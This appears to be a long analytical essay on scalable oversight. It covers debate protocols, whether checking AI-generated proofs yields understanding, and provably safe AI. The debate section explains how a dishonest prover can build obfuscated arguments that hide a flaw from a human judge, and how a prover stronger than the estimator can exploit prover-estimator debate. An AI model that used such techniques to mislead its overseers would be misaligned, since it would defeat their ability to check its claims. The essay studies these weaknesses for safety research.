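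Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The proof that the test works is short and well understood, so the critic might persuade the judge that someone would already have found any mistake in it. They worried more about cases where the two arguments look alike, and they gave a recipe for producing such cases.

Suppose the prover wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and offers the lemmas "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but finding out which means finding out whether A is true. The prover then splits each lemma again, using two more uncertain statements, B and C:

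| Lemma after two rounds | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A is false and B is false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four lemmas is false in every case. If nobody knows whether A, B and C are true, each lemma has a 75 per cent chance of being true. After 20 rounds there are about a million lemmas, and any one of them is almost certainly true. The four lemmas together still imply F, so an overseer who checks only the implications will find nothing wrong.

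Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, and found that the dishonest side could build such arguments for every problem they were studying. The honest arguments were also long and needed nearly all their steps. Two of them already had about 30 steps each when less than half of the tree was written out. In the largest disagreement about a final step, one side considered it certain and the other gave it 96 per cent. A lay judge can hardly settle such a small difference, but small doubts add up over 30 steps.

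An expert often knows from experience with similar problems that a conclusion is wrong, but that experience doesn't help locate the mistake in an argument built from different ideas. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would expose a flaw. A random search would expose one if the argument is fairly small or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

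One possible solution is to write down the whole argument in steps that people can judge, as in the 2023 doubly-efficient protocols, so that the critic can read all of it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is far too long to write.

### Prover-estimator debate

A newer protocol does not ask the critic to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an estimator, which only has to say how likely each lemma is to be true. The prover then has to show that a probability is wrong. They first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The corrected version works as follows:

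1. The prover says whether the main claim is true or false.
2. The estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
3. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into lemmas.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false lemmas, which also fixes a probability for each single lemma.
5. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities. The protocol works out whether the claim would be true in that case and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
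6. The prover picks one lemma, which becomes the new claim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
7. At the last level a human judge decides whether the remaining lemma is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The prover also receives an initial reward proportional to the probability the estimator gave its answer in step 1. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

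The protocol requires the estimator's probabilities for the lemmas to fit its probability for the claim, and its last probability to fit the judge's answer. If the estimator is wrong about the claim, it must either give inconsistent probabilities at some level or stay wrong until the judge decides.

### Stability

An estimator could try to slip from a wrong answer to a nearly right one by spreading its error thinly over many lemmas. Whether this works depends on how sensitive the claim is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever random errors change each lemma's true answer with probability at most ε,

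P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold for every ε and at every split that the debate might visit. The errors may also be correlated in the most damaging way. For example, if a claim depends on five lemmas, all of them true, an estimator can assign probability 1/5 to each lemma being the only false one. Its error is then 20 per cent on each lemma but 100 per cent on the claim, so ρ is 5.

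| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| The claim needs all five lemmas, and all are true | 5 |
| The claim needs any three of five lemmas, and all are true | 5/3 |
| Most studies of a drug find that it works, and in fact two-thirds do | 4 |

The last example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. ρ stays at about 4 even if there are thousands of studies, but it would be in the thousands for a claim that needs thousands of lemmas.

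### A case with numbers

In an example with one level of splitting, a claim is split into five lemmas and the protocol is designed for arguments with ρ = 5/3. The stakes rise by a factor of 5/3 at each stage, so the opening stage is worth at most 0.36, the comparison after the split up to 0.6, and the judge's decision up to 1. The prover says the claim is true.

| Situation | Opening | After the split | Judge | Prover's total |
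|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, any three lemmas suffice, honest estimator | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The same, but the estimator denies the claim and sticks to it | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same, but the estimator denies the claim and then admits that the lemmas are true | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| True claim that needs all five lemmas, and the estimator denies it | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False claim that needs all five lemmas, one of them false, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

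In the second row, the estimator has to report that at least three lemmas are false. Its best option is to give each lemma the same 40 per cent chance of being true. The prover picks any lemma and challenges the 40 per cent as too low. The judge finds the lemma true, and the prover gains 0.60. The estimator therefore loses 0.60 by denying the claim, compared with 0.36 if it had been honest.

In the last row, the estimator can tell that the claim is false but can't locate the flaw, so it gives each lemma an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks a lemma and says that 80 per cent is too low, the prover gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 once in five. That averages zero, so the estimator breaks even by giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. An honest critic would have lost most of these debates, because it would usually have attacked a true lemma.

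This also shows that one debate proves little. The lying prover comes out ahead in four debates out of five, and only its average result over many debates reveals that it is lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They designed the payoffs to train AIs to answer correctly, and don't claim that the judge can tell who is right in each debate.

### What the theorems guarantee

The completeness theorem covers an honest prover. Suppose the prover can correctly answer every lemma in its own argument for all but a small fraction γ of questions, and the argument is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. With d levels of splitting, the prover can then achieve an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of the questions, against any estimator with any amount of computing power.

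The soundness theorem says that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. In the example above, a prover that is right on 70 per cent of questions could average no more than about 0.25, compared with 0.36 for one that is always right. This theorem doesn't require stability, or a prover that understands its own lemmas.

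The proof of soundness builds the estimator by gradual correction, starting with equal probabilities. If the prover has any way to tell, on average, that these differ from the truth, they are adjusted in the direction of the difference and tested again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ends after a limited number of corrections. After that, if a prover picks out lemmas rated at 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of them will be true, so it gains almost nothing by challenging them.

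Nobody can build the estimator this way, because each correction uses the right answers, which the debate is meant to find. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, and one would have to be found by training. The estimator may also take a lot of compute, since its size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of lemmas per split and n is the length of the question. With five lemmas, four levels and a margin of a tenth of the honest prover's payoff, this comes to about 40 billion times n, before constant factors. This is only an upper limit, but given its size, the claim that the estimator needs effort "comparable" to the prover's seems optimistic.

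Together, the theorems imply that, under strict conditions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly if training reaches an equilibrium. Guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 5/3 and four levels, for example, requires the prover to have stable arguments that it fully understands for all but about 1 question in 1,300.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each lemma given the earlier ones, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and fixed it by using the overall probability of each lemma instead.

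### What a rejection means

In the fourth row of the table the claim was true, the prover was honest and every lemma was true, yet the prover received only 0.20. The estimator did better by denying the claim than by admitting it. With four levels of splitting, it can spread its error over 625 final lemmas, and the comparison becomes much worse for the prover:

- An honest prover with a stable argument expects at least 0.078.
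- An honest prover whose argument needs every lemma may get only 0.0016.
- A dishonest prover with an obfuscated argument gets 0 on average.

The second and third cases are almost impossible to tell apart without running at least hundreds of debates, and by then the assistants could have checked all the lemmas. If the protocol accepted the fragile argument for a true claim, it would also have to accept obfuscated arguments for false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to have the protocol reject both.

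From a rejection, the overseer therefore learns that the prover did not produce a stable argument that it could defend. The claim may be false, it may be true but have no stable argument, or it may have one that the prover couldn't find. If the prover has stable arguments for only a few true claims, a rejection is weak evidence that a claim is false, just as an AI's failure to find a formal proof is.

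A rejection is even less informative for a mathematical proof, since nearly every proof would be rejected. Several independent proofs of the same theorem would help only at the top of the tree, because each proof still depends on all its own lemmas. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for Lean proofs of mathematical lemmas and reserving the estimator for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

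Stability can be added artificially. In the 2025 discussion, Irving mentioned that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. But the prover would then have to answer questions about the rewritten problem, and it may not be able to, even if it understands the original. Completeness therefore requires both a stable argument and a prover that can answer questions about its own lemmas.

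### Objections and a first experiment

Beth Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always assumed that an overseer could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She saw the hard part as accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 revision kept the title, though its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate". Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about the problem should find it significant news that only completeness is at stake.

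Both seem to be right about different things. The protocol gives a dishonest prover no reason to obfuscate, which earlier recursive debate protocols could not guarantee. It does not help an overseer who needs to know whether a long proof is correct when every step in it is needed.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar AIs and fails if the prover is much stronger or very different. In the example, a prover that knows which lemma is false can claim that the theorem is true, wait for the estimator to give that lemma a probability of 80 per cent, and then say that 80 per cent is too high. It gains 0.8, more than twice its reward for being honest. The protocol therefore works with a weak human judge only if the estimator is as knowledgeable as the prover, and an overseer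 has to trust, or at least correctly reward, this second AI.

It is an open question whether training can produce such an estimator. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdict on each lemma, and rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

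Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its prover hardly changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the lemmas had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50 per cent.

Guan and Hou say that their result does not refute the protocol, but also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't support the second claim. The models could not split a claim into relevant lemmas, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when capable models do, and the debates were too shallow for the kind of obfuscation the protocol is meant to prevent. The result does show that incentives that are good in theory are not enough to make a weak model learn.

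A better test would need arguments with known hidden flaws and AIs able to produce them. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the original physics debates had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested a test that is close to an overseer's situation. Two AIs see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so checking the mathematics would not show whether the textbook proof uses the theorem. Pfau said he did not know what independent evidence would look like here.

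## Whether checking a proof gives understanding of it

When many assistants each check one piece of a proof, nobody expects any of them to understand the whole. It is less clear what to say about one person who checks every step. There is a simple argument that this person must understand the proof:

1. To understand why a theorem is true is to see how it follows from what we already accept.
2. A complete proof contains every step from what we accept to the theorem.
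3. So someone who has followed every step understands why the theorem is true.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré doubted in *Science and Method* (1908) that checking a proof gives understanding of it. He thought that most people who had confirmed each inference would still want to know why the inferences came in that order.

### Nine multiplications

If n is a whole number above 1, n⁴ + 4 is never prime. One proof multiplies n² + 2n + 2 by n² − 2n + 2. This gives nine products, and seven of them cancel out, leaving n⁴ + 4. Both factors are greater than 1, so n⁴ + 4 is not prime. For example, 5⁴ + 4 is 629, which is 37 × 17.

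Anyone who knows school algebra can check this in a minute. They will then be certain of the theorem and have a formula for the factors, but they may not know where the two factors came from or whether the method works for any other expression.

The missing idea is that n⁴ + 4 is almost a perfect square. Adding 4n² makes it (n² + 2)², so n⁴ + 4 equals (n² + 2)² − (2n)², and a difference of two squares always factorises. Someone who sees this can do several things that the checker may not be able to do:

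| Ability | In this case |
|---|---|
| Summarise the proof | Complete the square, then factorise the difference of two squares |
| Adapt it | n⁴ + 64 equals (n² + 8)² − (4n)², so it factorises too |
| Generalise it | The same method works for n⁴ + c² whenever 2c is a perfect square |
| Spot where an assumption is used | The smaller factor is (n − 1)² + 1, which equals 1 when n = 1, so the proof needs n > 1 |

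It seems reasonable to define understanding a proof as having such abilities. They come in degrees, and an overseer can test for them by asking someone to prove a slightly different theorem. On this definition, the simple argument fails at its last step, because a person can understand each step without understanding how the steps work together. Defenders of the argument could reply that someone who misses how the steps work together hasn't followed the proof. But then following a proof takes more than confirming routine steps, which may be all a weak verifier can do.

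Checking a proof can still help a person understand it. Someone who works through the nine products may notice how neatly they cancel and wonder why. A reader is much less likely to notice such a pattern in a proof with millions of lines.

### Surveyability

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and used thousands of hours of computer time to check them (Yu and Jia, 2025, *Truth Without Comprehension*).

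The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof should be convincing, formalisable and surveyable. A proof is surveyable if a mathematician can look over the whole of it and confirm it unaided. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, because a crucial lemma depended on a computer's work. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must accept a kind of experiment as part of a mathematical proof.

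Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then begins to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it. His reputation is so great that the other Martians add his results to their mathematics under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought people had better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but that the appeal to a computer had the same form as the appeal to Simon.

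An AI that writes unreadable prose proofs is in much the same position as Simon. A formal proof is different, because the overseer can trust a small checker that the AI did not write. With such a checker, the Martians would no longer need to trust Simon, but they still wouldn't know why his theorems were true.

Surveyability doesn't guarantee understanding either, since anyone can survey the nine multiplications without understanding them. But it affects whether people have a realistic chance of finding the plan. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres and could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Some later proofs are far longer. The certificate for a 2016 solution to a problem about colouring whole numbers took up about 200 terabytes, according to Yu and Jia.

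Yu and Jia propose that every proof should have a shortened version that its reader has the resources to check. A person might see the main contradiction in outline, while machines check the rest. Short codes called cryptographic hashes would replace the omitted parts. A hash lets the reader detect a change to an omitted part but does not show what that part does. Yu and Jia accept that nobody has a standard way to measure how much meaning a shortened version loses, and that some proofs may have no version that people can understand.

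### Knowing a theorem from a computer

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), the philosopher Tyler Burge replied to Tymoczko's claim that the four-colour theorem rests on an experiment. Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not depend on observation, as most people think is true of arithmetic. Burge argued that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless they have a reason for doubt. Reading a computer's output requires observation, as does listening to a colleague, but the observation only passes on the content and is not part of the justification. Burge concluded that people can know a theorem a priori from a computer proof.

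Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey asked whether this extends to modern AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem, because Appel and Haken's program automated reasoning of a kind that people already used. A large neural network's workings are opaque, so nobody can say that it does this too. But they argue that people can gain a priori knowledge from an opaque AI's proof, even one too long for anyone to survey, if a proof checker that automates human checking methods accepts it.

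This fits the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis well, since several independent checkers accepted it. Neither Burge's account nor Duede and Davey's requires the person to be able to explain or adapt the proof. Their dispute with Tymoczko is about how people know the theorem is true, so all of them could agree that nobody yet understands why it is true.

### Transferability

Mathematicians don't accept a randomised test as proof that a number is prime, even when the test is more reliable than most long proofs. One common test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that a composite number passes 20 independent rounds is below 1 in a trillion. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for refusing to count such tests as proofs, meaning no good reason to do with gaining true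 beliefs and avoiding false ones.

Kenny Easwaran offered a reason in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A randomised test is not transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random and did not repeat the test until it passed. The record of a zero-knowledge proof has the same defect.

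The formal check of the Riemann proof complicates this definition. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, so nobody has to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for it. But the reader becomes convinced by running a program, not by considering 17 million lines, so in practice the verdict is transferable but the reasons for it are not.

### What else proofs are for

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought that people argued over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand it, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with the argument. He measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people think. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he wrote that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota" of theorems and proofs.

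Thurston had learned this from experience. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised students not to enter it, because they thought he would soon finish the subject. He later decided that he had given people answers when they wanted his ways of thinking. In his next big project he spent much more time explaining the background, and others built on the work.

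In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought such a machine would be a disaster because people would stop looking for proofs, whereas Yudkowsky's Bob expected a similar box to speed up mathematics. Rav argued that mathematical knowledge lies mainly in the methods that proofs contain, and compared proofs to roads and theorems to bus stops. Attempts to prove Goldbach's conjecture, for example, have produced methods that mathematicians use on other problems, although the conjecture is still open.

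Rav perhaps underrates the value of knowing only whether a conjecture is true. A mathematician who knows this can stop trying to prove a false conjecture and has a reason to keep working on a true one. But Rav's argument explains why people might be disappointed by a correct proof of something they already believed.

### More confident in the whole than in its steps

Someone who sees how a proof works may trust it more than they trust any single step. If they just multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct, they would trust it less, since a proof of 100 steps that are each 90 per cent reliable would almost certainly contain an error. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Scott Viteri and Simon DeDeo, 2022) proposes an explanation for the higher trust.

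They treat a proof as a network of claims. Believing the premises makes the claims that follow from them more plausible, and a claim also becomes more plausible if it leads to other claims that look true. A reader might start with even odds on a claim that is linked to four others, all of which the reader believes. If the reader thinks each link is 90 per cent reliable and treats the four as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 9. The final odds are 6,561 to 1, or a probability of 99.98 per cent.

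The claim then supports the claims linked to it in the same way. Viteri and DeDeo found that as links become more reliable, belief can jump from uncertainty to near certainty across the whole network. They called this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. They found it in networks built from 48 proofs written in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and from five proofs they mapped by hand, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

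The paper proposes this as a model of how people come to believe proofs but does not test it by observing readers. The model fits how mathematicians often react to a gap, which they expect to repair because everything around it makes sense. But a reader who counts support in both directions, from a step to its consequences and back, may count the same evidence twice. A coherent false argument could produce the same jump in confidence, so an AI that is good at making its claims fit together could make a reader too confident. Lean's kernel avoids this problem by never accepting a step on the grounds that its consequences look right.

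### Shorter proofs about small networks

If understanding something lets people summarise it, the length of the shortest proof they can write about it might measure how well they understand it. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network calculates by studying its internal parts.

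"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower limits on how often small networks, trained to find the largest number in a list, give the right answer. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible lists. One proof runs the network on all of them, which gives an exact answer and requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. This proof can check lists in groups, which reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to on the order of 64³, or about 262,000.

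Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting points, and tried the approach on lists of several lengths. They measured what a proof left unexplained by how much of the network's calculation it had to treat as a black box. Shorter proofs seemed to both require and provide more understanding, and more accurate explanations gave tighter limits.

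However, the shortest proofs could guarantee less accuracy. A real network contains many small irregularities that no neat explanation covers, and a proof that skips them has to assume that they all reduce accuracy as much as possible. These worst-case assumptions add up, which Gross and colleagues saw as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

The method did help to test explanations, at least for tiny networks. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross studied networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, while earlier published explanations gave no useful guarantee. A reader could have found those earlier explanations convincing, so there is good reason to make people use an explanation before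 crediting them with understanding.

### Surprise accounting

A proof has to allow for the worst case, but an explanation doesn't. In 2024 Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks, proposed a way to score explanations that fall short of proof. He set it out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

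total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once we have the explanation

The remaining surprise and the length of the explanation are both measured in bits, and a lower total is better. For example, a program with ten yes-or-no inputs might answer "no" to all 1,024 combinations. If we expected each answer to be a coin toss, this result contains 1,024 bits of surprise. A table of the answers removes all of it but takes 1,024 bits to write, so the total does not fall. An explanation that the program says "yes" only when one value is both true and false, which is impossible, might take 30 bits and leave no surprise.

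The table is a sound proof that the program always outputs "no", but it explains nothing. Surprise accounting therefore separates certainty from explanation more clearly than proof length does. But the total depends on our prior expectations and on how we score an explanation, and both are hard to settle for a large network.

ARC then looked for tests that would be easier to score. Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Searching for inputs that would produce the output worked better than modelling the network's internal activity, even though the search relied less on an explanation of the network. In 2025 ARC set a goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its structure as accurately as sampling could with the same computing power. ARC released *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500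 parameters, as a challenge because researchers had not fully explained even networks that small.

### What Alpöge had not mastered

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof shows how someone can direct the search for a proof without understanding all of it. He started from a simpler version of the problem that he already understood and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full one. His note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an example of what Claude added. The argument needed a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links to study the primes up to X.

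Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint reported. According to IBTimes UK, the gaps in his knowledge included higher-rank automorphic forms, a large family of symmetrical functions. In a footnote he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". He could therefore explain the strategy, and he knew which other parts he might have summarised wrongly.

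Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports opposite reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago compared Alpöge to someone who had found the right volume in a library of every possible book and did not claim to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true.

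Length alone does not explain why mathematicians struggled to understand the Riemann proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, almost as many as the Riemann proof. Mathematicians already had Wiles's proof, so they could understand the theorem without reading the code. The Riemann proof came with only a four-page note. Alpöge later said that the figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, which several outlets had reported, was a joke, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* (2026).

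### Attempts to explain the proof

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude released a 76,000-line version of the proof, 99.6 per cent shorter than the original. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this version kept all five main theorems and passed independent checks. The team also released a more readable version that was about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines, so length is at best a rough measure of how well people can understand a proof.

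Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that shortening a proof requires understanding it. This may be true of a person working alone, but an AI can shorten a proof without any person understanding the result. Some of the cuts may also have been easy, since Alpöge admitted that the original code was "full of garbage".

An account by Michael Rubinstein, who had also repeated the computer checks, may have helped human readers most. It explains the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These properties conflict, much as a whole number divisible by 1,000 must be 0 if it is smaller than 1,000 in size. A mathematician can remember that idea and try it elsewhere, and it would have been hard to find by reading the code line by line.

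Two much longer accounts followed, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full when Root.cz reported on them. They may depart from the formal proof, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* on 2 December. She drew on the original proof, Sernau's shorter version and Rubinstein's account, and left out most of the calculation to show the main idea. A reader of her note might understand the proof better than someone who had checked a million lines of it, but be much less able to confirm that it is correct.

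On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check found that its Lean code compiled but relied on three extra axioms. These were meant to state known theorems, and someone still had to confirm that they did.

### Learning from earlier AI proofs

Mathematicians have had more time to study some earlier results. In October, OpenAI released several, including a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found many familiar ideas in it. He said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had "toyed with" these ideas but perhaps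 lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them.

In an even better example, Claude tried to settle the Riemann Hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and failed, but made progress on a related problem. Anthropic says that Claude recommended having a human number theorist validate its findings, and that two of the company's mathematicians examined how the work related to earlier results. Live Science reports in *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* that Youness Lamzouri, a specialist at the University of Lorraine, then proved Claude's result by a different and more intuitive route and went beyond it.

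Lamzouri clearly passed the test of generalising. But he was already an expert, and he gained his understanding by building his own proof. A less expert overseer who only confirmed Claude's steps could not expect to learn as much.

On 9 October, six weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao gave a lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". As The Indian Express reported, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was now harming mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an AI that reaches the solution too quickly may stop people from trying other routes.

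Lamzouri's work suggests that people can keep exploring after an AI has found an answer, at least if some of them know the area well and still want to. Companies could also publish more of the exploration. Claude tried more than 600 approaches in its first attempt on the Riemann Hypothesis. If Tao is right, mathematicians might learn more from a clear account of why those approaches failed than from another million lines of accepted code.

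## What a proof about an AI system shows about its safety

An overseer deciding whether to switch on a powerful AI system mainly wants to know whether it will do harm. Some researchers think that only machine-checked proofs can settle this reliably.

### Programs that carry a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe how people could use programs written by an AI they do not trust:

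1. People write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must and must not do. AIs may help them.
2. The untrusted AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A simple checker, which the AI did not write, accepts or rejects the proof.
4. Secure hardware runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to drones, AI chips and DNA synthesisers, which would not act without a proof that the action was safe. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules. In 2024 they joined 15 other researchers to propose a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that the system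 meets the specification in that model.

Take a program that controls the drain of a small reservoir, which overflows above 100 units of water. According to the world model, at most 3 units flow in each minute and an open drain removes 5. The specification is that the reservoir never overflows. The program reads the level once a minute and opens the drain for that minute if the level is 90 or more. The proof is short:

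1. The level starts at 93 or below.
2. If the level is below 90, it will be below 93 a minute later.
3. If the level is between 90 and 93, the drain opens, and the level will be at most 91 a minute later.
4. So no reading is ever above 93. The level can rise by at most 3 between readings, so it never passes 96.

In computer science, an invariant is a property that every step preserves, such as "at most 93". A checker can confirm this proof almost instantly, and the proof covers every minute the program runs. It holds whether or not the AI that wrote the program meant well. But if a storm brings in 10 units a minute, the reservoir will overflow even though the theorem is still true.

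### What the argument needs

The case for relying on such proofs has four premises:

1. People can specify formally what counts as harm.
2. The world model is accurate wherever harm could arise.
3. An AI can find a proof that the system never causes harm in that model.
4. The checker accepts only valid proofs.

If all four are true, a system whose proof passes the check will not cause harm.

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) questions whether the checker can be trusted, because any chain of checkers ends with a person whose mind nobody can verify. This is a minor worry here, since Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long.

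Specifying harm is much harder. A program that never closes the drain also keeps the reservoir from overflowing, but it leaves the town without water. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, suggested that a weak verifier could question a stronger AI until the chance of being deceived fell below 2^−100, and that each generation of AI could then check the next. The method works for properties with an exact definition, such as being prime. Carlson grants that the field has no precise definition of safety, so the 2^−100 bound would apply only to whatever property people used instead.

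Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people can start with easier specifications. For example, they think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification leaves out something its writers would want.

The world model raises a similar problem. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. His main example is the proposal that DNA synthesisers should require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a new virus may affect a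 whole body for years. It would be easier to prove that a synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, but this would not protect anyone from a new one.

Engineers already use formal tools on machines that act in the physical world, but they prove much less about them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used one to look for design errors in a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software may account for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

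*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more sweeping objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Bridges designed with Newton's physics did not fall down when Einstein revised it, so this seems less pressing than ordinary errors, such as underestimating the rain that can make a reservoir overflow.

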